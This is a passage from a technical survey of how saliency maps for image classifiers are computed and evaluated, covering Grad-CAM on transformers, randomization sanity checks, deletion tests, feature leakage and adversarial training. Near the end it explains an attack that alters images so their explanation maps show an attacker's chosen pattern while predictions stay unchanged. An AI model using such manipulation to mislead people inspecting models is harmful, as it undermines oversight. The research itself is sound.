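where $v_{ic}$ is channel *c* of the patch's value and $w_c$ is the derivative of the matching score with respect to that channel of the attention output. The factor $\lambda_i$ is a "loosened" attention weight, computed without the strict softmax. Softmax turns comparison scores of 10, 7 and 6 into weights of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so an ordinary attention map of CLIP often shows only a few isolated patches. The same method can also score the words of the text.

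Zhao and colleagues deleted and restored pixels in the order given by each map, and report that Grad-ECLIP was more faithful than earlier methods. When they applied Grad-CAM to the output of the second-to-last layer, it highlighted unrelated points. However, Grad-ECLIP's loosened weights aren't the weights CLIP used, so a patch can look important even though the model gave its value almost no weight.

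### How the methods compare

Chefer and colleagues masked pixels from most to least relevant and measured ViT-B/16's accuracy, which should fall quickly if the map is right. The area under the accuracy curve was 17.0% for their method, 20.1% for rollout and 34.1% for Grad-CAM. But they tested only one of many possible versions of Grad-CAM, based on the class token in the last attention layer. They called this version "the best way we found".

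More recent results don't give a consistent ranking. Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, though not Chefer's method or Grad-ECLIP. Their results for ViT-B/16 include:

| Method | Brightest point inside the object's box | Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness estimate | Change under small input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 93% | −0.001 | 0.013 | 1.94 |
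| Grad-CAM++ | 49% | 0.023 | 0.015 | 17.18 |
| AttnLRP | 83% | −0.009 | −0.025 | 0.93 |
| Attention rollout | 64% | −0.023 | −0.120 | 0.09 |

The two faithfulness measures, a correlation and an estimate, compare a map's values with the changes in output when pixels are altered, and higher is better. Grad-CAM, read from the normalized tokens of the last block, was clearly the best of these methods at locating objects, where a random point scores 61%, but its faithfulness scores, like nearly all the others, were close to zero. The faithfulness correlation varied by 0.22 to 0.25 from image to image, far more than it differed between methods, and a statistical test across all eight networks found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). The methods differed somewhat more clearly on the faithfulness estimate, but not significantly after correction for multiple tests. Nishankar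 and colleagues also took the absolute value of every map first, which removes the distinction AttnLRP makes between evidence for and against a class.

Grad-CAM++ did worse than a random point and was very unstable. In a rerun on 100 images, its median change was 2.0, but the change for one image was 523. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to occasional near-zero denominators in its weights.

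Grad-CAM also failed on EfficientViT, a transformer whose attention takes less computation. In the larger version, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the box for only 55% of images. *HiLRP* attributes this to the lack of a final spatial feature map, but Nishankar and colleagues found that the model has one, a 7 by 7 grid. They point instead to the grid's features, which varied about half as much between positions as Swin's.

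In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), Grad-CAM did no better than a random map on a small ViT that classifies defects on silicon wafers. Its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.492, compared with 0.480 for the random map and 0.221 for rollout. The paper took the Grad-CAM map from the last encoder layer. If that means the layer's output, the patch gradients were zero, and this result is little evidence of how Grad-CAM performs at other locations. Rollout's advantage didn't hold on photographs of defective products, where a method that masks random parts of the image did better.

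Two studies of altered architectures differ on whether Grad-CAM or rollout is more faithful. *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) combined convolution and attention to outline foot ulcers. Grad-CAM matched the wounds better, but rollout was slightly more faithful. On 200 images, the insertion score minus the deletion score was −0.069 for rollout and −0.116 for Grad-CAM. Both numbers are negative, so neither map ranked the regions well. Jeanneret and colleagues built a transformer whose logits are exact sums of contributions from patches. When they restored ImageNet images from black, the exact contributions scored 0.57, Grad-CAM 0.49 and rollout 0.40, where higher is better. The exact maps were also best on most of their other tests, but the design lowered ImageNet accuracy to 75.0%, from 81.1% for a comparable standard transformer.

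### What a paper needs to report

Wall and colleagues ask authors who use Grad-CAM on a transformer to state the layer and the location within it, the output they differentiated (and whether they took it before or after softmax), how they averaged the gradients and combined the heads, and how they turned tokens into a grid. They don't recommend one version of the method. A citation can replace the implementation details only if the cited work gives them, and the original Grad-CAM paper doesn't give them for transformers.

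For ViT-B/16, one sentence could be a sufficient description: "We used the normalized tokens before attention in block 12, averaged the gradients of the predicted class's logit over the 196 patch tokens, dropped the class token, applied ReLU to the weighted sum, and enlarged the 14 by 14 grid by bilinear interpolation." Authors should also name the trained model and say how they scaled the colours.

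## Tests of whether a map reflects the model

A heatmap described fully enough for other researchers to reproduce may still have little to do with how the network reached its prediction. The two main ways to test this are to change the network and see whether the map changes, or to change the image where the map is brightest and see whether the prediction changes.

### Randomizing the network

An edge detector is a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. It involves no trained network, so it can't explain a prediction. Yet Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that its output looks strikingly similar to some saliency maps. They therefore proposed tests that don't depend on how convincing a map looks. The best known is cascading randomization:

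1. Make a map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which computes the logits, with random numbers and make the map again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, make another map, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

If a map depends on what the network learned, it should change substantially as more layers are randomized. Adebayo and colleagues also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained, to show which layers a map depends on.

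In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network can do this only by memorizing the labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, they can't be showing how images relate to labels.

These tests covered Inception v3 and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps barely changed no matter which layers, or how many, had random weights. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation's maps changed visibly but still gave positive importance to most of the digit, while Grad-CAM's maps became more fragmented.

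Grad-CAM's passing result depends partly on how similarity is measured. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. On this index, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input pass or fail this test depending on whether the user keeps the sign of the map's values. When only the top layers were randomized, the rank correlation between the signed maps from before and after fell to about zero, while the correlation between their absolute values remained much higher. In the maps of a bird, the outline was still visible after many layers had been randomized.

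The outline survives because both methods multiply the gradient by the image. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients, the structure of the image still dominated the result, especially for digits on a black background. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues measured the effect in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) by leaving the multiplication out of Integrated Gradients. The maps then looked random from the third randomized layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original was about half that of the usual version.

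Kokhlikyan and colleagues also tested BERT, a language model, on judging whether sentences are positive or negative. Both versions of Integrated Gradients changed as soon as the top layer was randomized. A word's importance is a sum over the many numbers that represent it, so positive and negative values can cancel out. These numbers also have no visible outline to preserve. They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication.

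A method can pass the test and still produce maps that show edges. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides a single filter over the image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The derivative for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights connecting it to units that are on. In a uniform area, neighbouring units are either all on or all off, so the derivative is the same throughout. At an edge, some are on and others off, so the derivative differs and the edge appears in the map, even if the filter is random. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, SmoothGrad passes the test, but its maps turn into noisy edge drawings as the layers become random.

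### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained why discarding negative signals makes guided backpropagation's maps nearly independent of the prediction. They studied a network with one layer of random filters and random weights connecting the filters to the logits. They proved that with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class the user chooses. The input gradient returns random noise, which is correct for a random network.

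An example with two pixels shows the mechanism. Suppose a patch of the image is (1, 0) and four filters respond to it, two with weights (1, 1) and two with weights (1, −1). In each pair, one filter raises the logit with a weight of 1 and the other lowers it with a weight of −1. The gradient is

$$(1, 1) - (1, 1) + (1, -1) - (1, -1) = (0, 0)$$

Guided backpropagation drops the two negative terms and gives

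$$(1, 1) + (1, -1) = (2, 0)$$

which is the patch itself at twice the brightness. For another class, all four signs might be reversed. Guided backpropagation would then keep the other filter in each pair and give (2, 0) again.

The same thing happens with many random filters. A filter responds to a patch only if its weights roughly match the patch, so the average of the responding filters resembles the patch. In the true gradient, positive and negative weights from the layer above cancel this average out. Nie and colleagues calculated that, for filters covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, on the order of 1,000 are enough to bring the error below 0.1.

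The deconvnet gives noise in this network because it ignores which filters responded. Adding max pooling makes it behave much like guided backpropagation, since pooling sends the signal back only to the strongest responses.

The theorem covers random weights, but Nie and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a trained VGG-16. For a photograph of a tabby cat, they compared maps for the predicted class with maps for randomly chosen classes. The input gradient's maps changed greatly with the class, while those of the deconvnet and guided backpropagation barely changed.

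Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) showed in *When Explanations Lie* that some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation have a related fault. If a method passes back only positive relevance, each layer mixes the values it receives, and the differences between classes shrink. Suppose each layer has two units. The first sends 60% of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 40% to the second, and the second does the reverse. Two classes that start with relevance (1, 0) and (0, 1) have (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) after one layer. After three layers they have (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), which would be indistinguishable in a heatmap.

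Sixt and colleagues proved that the product of such a chain of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix that always returns the same pattern, up to scale. In their VGG-16 example, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical. Of the modified forms of backpropagation they tested, only DeepLIFT avoided this, because it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. The earlier randomization results for LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are consistent with this.

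### Does a failure depend on the images?

A map can also stay the same because the region it should highlight stays the same. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, and even a random network responds to it more than to the black background. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the original tests mix up the effects of the method and the task. The task determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher uses to test it.

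Their revised test averages over several tasks for which the same image could serve. If $S(x; M_t)$ is the map for image *x* from a network trained on task *t*, and *M′* is a random network, the effect of training on the map is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big) \, P(t \mid x)$$

The original test includes only the usual task for each dataset. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks in which the correct map should clearly differ from a random network's:

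- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For an intact digit, guided backpropagation's map for this network differed clearly from its map for a random one.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each picture of a digit. One network learned to recognize the addition and another the digit, each with 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label.
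- They placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a chosen group of classes. It was right about 77% of the time. Its maps highlighted only the relevant photograph, while those of a random network highlighted both.

Raw gradients and guided backpropagation both passed. The evidence is example maps without similarity scores, but it shows that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. It doesn't answer the other objection, that the maps barely depend on the class, because these experiments changed the network but not the class.

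The result can also depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied a version of guided backpropagation to several networks that draw boxes around objects, and reported that the maps from one of them failed the randomization test.

### Problems with the similarity scores

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from two conflicting results for guided backpropagation. The method does badly on tests that randomize the network. But when they replaced the 30 brightest regions of each image with blurred copies, its maps predicted the fall in the class probability better, on average over 1,000 ImageNet images, than raw gradients, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients did.

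Part of the explanation is that the similarity scores reward noise. SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between corresponding patches of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two unrelated maps of random noise have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is very low and they get an excellent result. Gradients of deep ReLU networks are noisy already, so they score well partly for that reason. The same bias may have counted against Grad-CAM's smooth maps.

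The early stages of cascading randomization also leave much of the network unchanged, since the lower layers keep their trained weights. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a correct map should leave the lake dark before and after the upper layers are randomized.

Strong features also tend to stay important when weights are randomized. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two groups with the same number of values, one group ten times as strong as the other. The theorem of Binder and colleagues implies that the weaker group has about a 3% chance or less of contributing more. In residual networks, skip connections carry information past a randomized layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer near the top of ResNet-34, the logits before and after were still clearly correlated, so a faithful map should also have stayed similar.

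They accept that a map should change when the weights do, but recommend using the test only to detect whether the map changes at all. Ranking methods by how much their maps change would favour the noisiest one.

A map's failure on a test is informative if the network's output has changed and the correct map should have changed too. The failing map is then unsuitable for finding faults in that network, because it would look the same if the network had learned something else. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way.

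### Removing what the map marks

Removal tests change the image and keep the network fixed. For a deletion curve, researchers remove regions from brightest to dimmest in the map and record the class probability after each step. If the map is right, the probability falls quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the regions in the same order, so a large area is good.

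The order of removal matters because regions can share evidence. For example, the function f = max(x₁, x₂) equals 1 at (1, 1). If removing an input means setting it to 0, removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. A map that scores each input by the effect of removing it alone would give both inputs zero, even though the output depends on them. The same can happen with a photograph of two dogs, because either dog may be enough for the class "dog".

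A deletion curve can detect shared evidence because the removals accumulate, but only if the map ranks the inputs well. Suppose a third input, x₃, has no effect. Removing the inputs in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ gives outputs of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and an area of 0.50. The order x₁, x₃, x₂ gives 1, 1, 1 and 0, and an area of 0.83. Single removals can't identify the better order, because all three inputs score zero. Insertion has the reverse problem with a function like min(x₁, x₂), where restoring either input alone doesn't change the output.

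### Removal without unfamiliar images

Removing part of an image requires replacing it with something else. A black rectangle is unlike anything in the ordinary photographs a network was trained on, so the network's score may fall because of the rectangle rather than the missing evidence. Binder and colleagues used a blurred copy because it removes texture but preserves the colours. They acknowledge, however, that the altered images are still partly implausible and that different replacements give different results.

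ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", avoids this problem by training on the altered images. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes the procedure, which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018:

1. Make a map for every training image.
2. Remove the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 10%.
3. Train an entirely new classifier on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
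4. Repeat with larger shares of pixels. If the maps mark the important pixels, accuracy should fall sharply.

Several well-known methods did little better than a random ranking in ROAR. But ROAR needs a new training run for each method and each share of pixels, and it tests the new networks rather than the one the maps explain. Suppose the label depends on max(x₁, x₂), the two inputs usually agree, and the original network uses only x₁. A correct map then marks x₁. But after x₁ is removed, the new network can learn to use x₂ and remain accurate, so the correct map would get a poor score.

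The replacement value can also distort ROAR's results. If all removed pixels turn grey, the shape of the grey area may reveal the class, for example by showing the outline of a bird. ROAD ("remove and debias") fills the gaps with values estimated from neighbouring pixels, which keeps the images closer to the training data, and it doesn't retrain the network.

### Boxes around objects

Localization tests compare the map with an object that a person has marked. The simplest is the pointing game, which takes the brightest point of each map and counts a hit if it lies inside the object's box or outline. The score is the share of hits. The test needs no altered images, but objects in photographs are often large and central, so random points can also score well, as they did in the comparison of transformer methods.

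Draelos and Carin's objection to judging maps by their overlap with objects also applies to the pointing game, because the box shows where the object is, not what the network used. A map that always highlights the object would get a perfect score, even if it did not depend on the network. Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs are a better test, because the label depends on only one of them. An accurate network must use that photograph, so there is good reason to expect the map to highlight it.

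Some applied papers combine several of these tests. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, checked their Grad-CAM maps with deletion, insertion and cascading randomization before concluding that their network uses the signing hand. The combination is stronger than any one test because randomization can detect a map that only traces edges, and deletion can detect one that depends on the weights but marks the wrong places. The results also depend on how researchers run each test.

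### A breast MRI study of the tests themselves

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, published in September 2026, examined how such choices affect the ranking of methods. It used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. A transformer classified each scan from its slices, with 57% accuracy on the 116 test scans. The study compared seven kinds of heatmap by removing patches in steps of 5%.

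It tried four ways to remove a patch. Three replaced it with a fixed value: a black far darker than anything in the scans, an equally extreme white, or the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, changes no pixels. It excludes the patch from the transformer's attention calculations, so the patch can't influence the result. The areas under the deletion curves, where lower is better, include:

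| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the methods barely differed from a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse. All of them clearly beat the random order when attention masking was used instead. A researcher who used only black patches could have concluded that none of the maps was informative.

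The best method also varied. Gradient Attention Rollout, which adds gradients to attention rollout, came first with black patches, and Grad-CAM with white patches and with the darkest value. With attention masking, the two tied over the full deletion curve. Gradient Attention Rollout led over the first 30% of removals (0.110 against 0.117), and Grad-CAM led on insertion (0.637 against 0.621). These differences are small and the confidence intervals overlap, so the study provides little evidence that either method is better. Both clearly beat HiResCAM and Grad-SAM on the full deletion curve, except with black patches.

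A larger change came from how the study treated classes. Plain attention maps don't depend on the class, which puts them at a disadvantage when the test measures the probability of one class. To compare them on equal terms, the study averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients so that evidence for different classes would not cancel out. With attention masking, the areas under the deletion curves were:

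| Method | Map for one class | Map averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Attention in the last layer | n/a | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | n/a | 0.413 |

Grad-CAM fell from joint first to last, with a score close to the random order's 0.512. This suggests that much of its advantage over attention maps comes from information about the class. But the averaged version also replaces the ReLU with absolute values, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the class.

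The maps' appearance did not predict these scores well. In a malignant example, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, but their deletion scores differed substantially. For a scan without a lesion, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout produced different maps, although their scores were similar overall.

The study recommends using attention masking for transformers, comparing class-specific maps separately from general ones, and testing maps quantitatively before interpreting them clinically. It warns against treating a medically plausible map as a faithful one, since a network may rely on something other than the lesion. Because it covers one dataset and one architecture, with moderate accuracy, the study can't establish which method is best elsewhere, but it shows that a single deletion score isn't enough to choose one.

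### Gradient maps against search

One can also search directly for regions that preserve or destroy a prediction. Gu and colleagues compared the two approaches in July 2026. They divided each image into 64 regions. Greedy search tries every remaining region, adds the one that improves the score most, and repeats until it has ranked all of them. Their method, TRACE, first tests random sets of eight regions. It keeps the best fifth, makes their regions more likely in the next round, and stops after five rounds of 32 sets. Greedy search then ranks the remaining regions.

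The results for images that the networks classified correctly include:

| Method | ResNet-101: insertion | ResNet-101: deletion | CLIP RN101: insertion | CLIP RN101: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.466 | 0.375 | 0.339 | 0.210 |
| RISE | 0.622 | 0.248 | 0.450 | 0.111 |
| Greedy search | 0.841 | 0.130 | 0.668 | 0.046 |
| TRACE, then greedy search | 0.848 | 0.142 | 0.685 | 0.072 |

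RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the network's score for the masked image. A form of Integrated Gradients did about as well as the raw gradient on CLIP (0.343 for insertion and 0.219 for deletion). Search did far better on both measures, but greedy search took about 4,100 forward passes per image.

The insertion scores overstate the advantage of search because TRACE looks for regions that give a high class probability when the rest of the image is hidden, and the insertion curve measures that same probability. Gradient maps are not optimized for it. Starting with TRACE improved insertion slightly but made deletion worse on both networks, so the regions that best preserve a prediction are not necessarily the ones whose removal lowers its probability most.

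An image may not have a single correct ranking of its regions either. Gu and colleagues searched for the best set of four regions in each image and compared it with the top four from a search for eight regions. On average, the two sets of four had only 43% of their regions in common. Random variation in the search may account for some of the difference, but regions that share evidence, like the inputs of the max function, would also produce it.

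Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, found a similar trade-off in networks that assign a class to every pixel. They made one map by masking each cell of a 14 by 14 grid and measuring the fall in the class probability, and compared it with versions of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. They then took the 20% of the target's pixels that each map ranked highest and covered them with the image's average value. Covering the pixels chosen by the masking map lowered the probability most, though this map too had an advantage in a test based on masking. The HiResCAM version was the fastest and changed least when they added noise or altered the brightness. The Grad-CAM version ranked first on insertion, apparently because that measure favours broad maps.

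## Why a gradient can misstate what a network has learned

Backpropagation computes gradients exactly, but a gradient map can mislead even when the calculation is correct. People usually want to know what a network relies on, and the derivative of one score at one image may not show this. Researchers have made several arguments for this view, and each has a reply that limits its scope.

### A single logit has no fixed meaning

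Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels out when softmax divides by their sum. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that this amount can be a function of the input, *g*(*x*). Adding it leaves every probability unchanged but changes the gradient of every logit by the gradient of *g*, so a saliency map computed from those gradients can change too.

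Suppose a network has two inputs and two classes, with logits 3x₁ and x₁. Adding 10x₂ to both logits has these effects:

| | Original network | After adding 10x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the first logit | (3, 0) | (3, 10) |
| Gradient of the second logit | (1, 0) | (1, 10) |
| Gradient of their difference | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Probability of the first class at x = (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.88 |

A map of the first logit now marks x₂ as the more important input, although x₂ has no effect on the probabilities. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not penalize such a term.

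In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) modified VGG19, a large ImageNet network, without changing its output probabilities. They summed all channels in the top left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added it to every logit. The Grad-CAM map computed from the "soccer ball" logit moved from the ball to the top left corner of the image, and the map for "maze" moved to the same corner. Maps computed from the probabilities stayed the same.

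One remedy is to differentiate a probability, a loss or the difference between two logits, because the gradient of *g* then cancels out. In the loss gradient behind the contrastive maps, for example, it appears once with a minus sign and once multiplied by the class probabilities, which sum to 1, so *g* does not affect those maps. For evaluation, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that deletion tests measure the change in probability or accuracy, because a change in a logit may come entirely from *g*.

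The remedy has drawbacks. Probabilities saturate, so in the example the derivative of the first class's probability with respect to x₁ falls from 0.21 at x₁ = 1 to 0.00009 at x₁ = 5. The derivative of the difference between the logits stays at 2, but the user has to choose which second class to compare with the first. Even with the remedy, the gradient can change greatly while the network's behaviour barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a small, rapidly oscillating term, ε sin(*mx*), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and *m* = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative can change by 10.

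Neither probabilities nor logits worked best for every method in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024). CAM-based methods tended to do better with probabilities and methods like Integrated Gradients with logits, while results for plain gradients fluctuated.

The argument proves that logit gradients can be arbitrary, but those of ordinary networks clearly aren't, since their maps often highlight the object. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret suggest treating the exponential of a logit as an unnormalized estimate of how common an image is within a class. The logit's gradient then points towards more typical images of the class, and it will have a sensible structure if the estimate is roughly right.

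They tested this on small photographs in 100 classes by training some networks to improve the implicit estimate and others to make it worse. When they replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients, the networks with improved estimates kept the most accuracy, followed by the ordinary network and then those with degraded estimates. The improved networks' gradients were also better than the ordinary network's at finding pixels the ordinary network didn't need. So an orderly map may partly describe what a class looks like, and not only how this network recognizes it. The network with the degraded estimate classified more accurately than the one trained directly to improve it (74.9% against 72.2%), so orderly gradients didn't mean better classification.

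### Feature leakage

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset in which one part of every image is irrelevant by design. Each BlockMNIST image has two 28-by-28-pixel blocks, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a square crossed by lines, which is the same for both classes. Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the square changed almost none of their predictions.

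The input gradients still highlighted both blocks, in both a ResNet-18 and a simple fully connected network. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. The gradient marks places where other images contain evidence, even if this image has none there. To test this explanation, they trained new networks on images in which the digit was always on top. The gradients then highlighted only the digit.

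A smaller example shows how leakage arises. Suppose an input has ten values. One of the first five is 1 or −1, and its sign is the label. The other nine values are 0. The sum of the first five values classifies every input correctly, but its derivative is 1 for all five, whichever one carries the signal. Shah and colleagues proved that one optimal solution for a very wide network with one hidden layer likewise has equally large gradients at all the positions where a signal can occur and zero gradients everywhere else.

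Gradient times input would solve the small example, because the four inactive values are zero. It doesn't work in general, because the square in BlockMNIST also has bright pixels. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and a method that covers patches of the image all leaked on BlockMNIST.

The gradient may still be correct here as a measure of sensitivity. If someone drew part of a digit over the square, the score could well change, and the derivative reflects this. Shah and colleagues accept that the behaviour is natural in hindsight, but people use these maps to find the parts of the present image that mattered, and someone who sees the square light up will wrongly conclude that the network used it.

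To look for the problem in real images, Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of their gradients. They trained one new network on images that kept only the top-ranked pixels and another on images that kept only the bottom-ranked ones. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the first network should be more accurate. For ordinary ResNets on two sets of photographs, it was less accurate whenever the images kept fewer than about 40% of their pixels. For a fully connected network on photographs of house numbers, it was more accurate. Like ROAR, this test assumes that retrained networks learn the same features as the original, so BlockMNIST is stronger evidence.

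### Why adversarial training gives cleaner maps

Adversarial training searches for the small change to each training image that raises the loss most, and trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. The gradients of networks trained this way highlighted only the digit in BlockMNIST and passed the test with retained pixels on all four real datasets.

The ten-value example suggests why. Suppose an attacker can change every value by up to 0.35, the limit Shah and colleagues used in their own version of this experiment. If the third value is 1, the sum of the first five is 1. Lowering all five by 0.35 reduces the sum to −0.75, and the classifier is wrong. Suppose instead that the network ignores values between −0.35 and 0.35 and counts only the excess beyond that range. Its score starts at 0.65 and falls to 0.30 under the same attack, so its answer stays correct. Its gradient is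 also zero everywhere except at the third value. Each unnecessary nonzero derivative gives the attacker another way to change the score, so training against attacks removes it.

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) give a more general account. Realistic images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Some small changes to an image produce another realistic image, but most produce an unrealistic one. A network must respond to some of the realistic changes to tell classes apart, but it can ignore the unrealistic ones without losing accuracy on real images. A penalty on sensitivity should therefore mainly remove responses to unrealistic changes. Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small changes, a network is insensitive in the unrealistic directions exactly when its gradient lies in the realistic ones.

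They also proved that the gradient of an ideal classifier is zero on parts of the image unrelated to the class. The proof assumes that such parts exist. In a dataset with many varied classes, even the background may be evidence for the class, and then the ideal gradient would cover the whole image.

More robustness isn't always better. Srinivas and colleagues trained networks with increasing levels of robustness and compared their gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates which changes make an image more typical. As robustness increased, the similarity rose and then fell. Past the peak, the networks also stopped responding to changes that distinguish the classes, and their accuracy dropped steeply.

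A cleaner map can therefore be more accurate, as it is in BlockMNIST, but it explains the robust network, which may rely on different features from the ordinary network that someone may be using. Similarity to a diffusion model also measures whether gradients fit the data, not whether they describe the network accurately.

Stability is a further issue. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) links stable predictions to stable maps through a limit on how fast a network's output can change. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found this link incomplete. Adversarial training made maps steadier when noise was added to the image, but the maps changed more relative to the change in the logits. To address this, they blur the feature maps after the network's first block during adversarial training, pass the result through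 a layer that mixes the channels, and add the output to the original feature maps.

They compared the three kinds of training on three datasets. The results for input gradients on two of them were:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10: sparsity of the map | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10: map change relative to logit change | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
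| CIFAR-10: faithfulness | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette: accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette: sparsity of the map | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette: map change relative to logit change | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette: faithfulness | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Lower scores are better only for the relative change. Smoothing recovered some of the lost stability, though very little on CIFAR-10, and ordinary training was still the most stable. ROAD, the removal test that fills gaps from neighbouring pixels, measures faithfulness. On CIFAR-10, faithfulness improved much less than the maps' appearance. With Integrated Gradients on pictures of clothing, faithfulness fell from 0.32 under ordinary training to 0.28 with smoothing.

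People put more trust in classifications that came with cleaner maps. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students experienced in computer vision to rate, from 1 to 5, whether each map made them trust the classification. The average was 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. But the maps came from CIFAR-10 and the pictures of clothing, where the ordinary networks were about ten percentage points more accurate than the others, so the students trusted the most accurate networks least.

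### Changing the map but not the prediction

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that someone can choose a map in advance and alter an image until the network produces it. They start from an image *x* and a target map $h^t$, and use gradient descent to find an altered image *x′* that minimizes

$$\| h(x') - h^t \|^2 + \gamma \, \| g(x') - g(x) \|^2$$

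Here *h* is the map, *g* is the network's output, and γ sets the weight of the second term. The first term moves the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output the same. In one example, a photograph of a dog got the map of a cat. In another, the map spelled out "this explanation was manipulated".

The attack worked on VGG-16 for all six methods tested, including the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, with 100 images for each. The changes to the images were barely visible, every predicted class stayed the same, and the output typically changed by about 0.001.

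All the images that get the same score form a surface in the space of pixel values, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker who moves along this surface leaves the score unchanged, but the gradient turns quickly if the surface curves sharply. For example, the score x₁ + 0.001 sin(10,000x₂) contains the same ripple as before. At x₂ = 0, its gradient is (1, 10). Raising x₂ by about 0.0003, to the point where the sine is zero again, gives the same score but a gradient of (1, −10).

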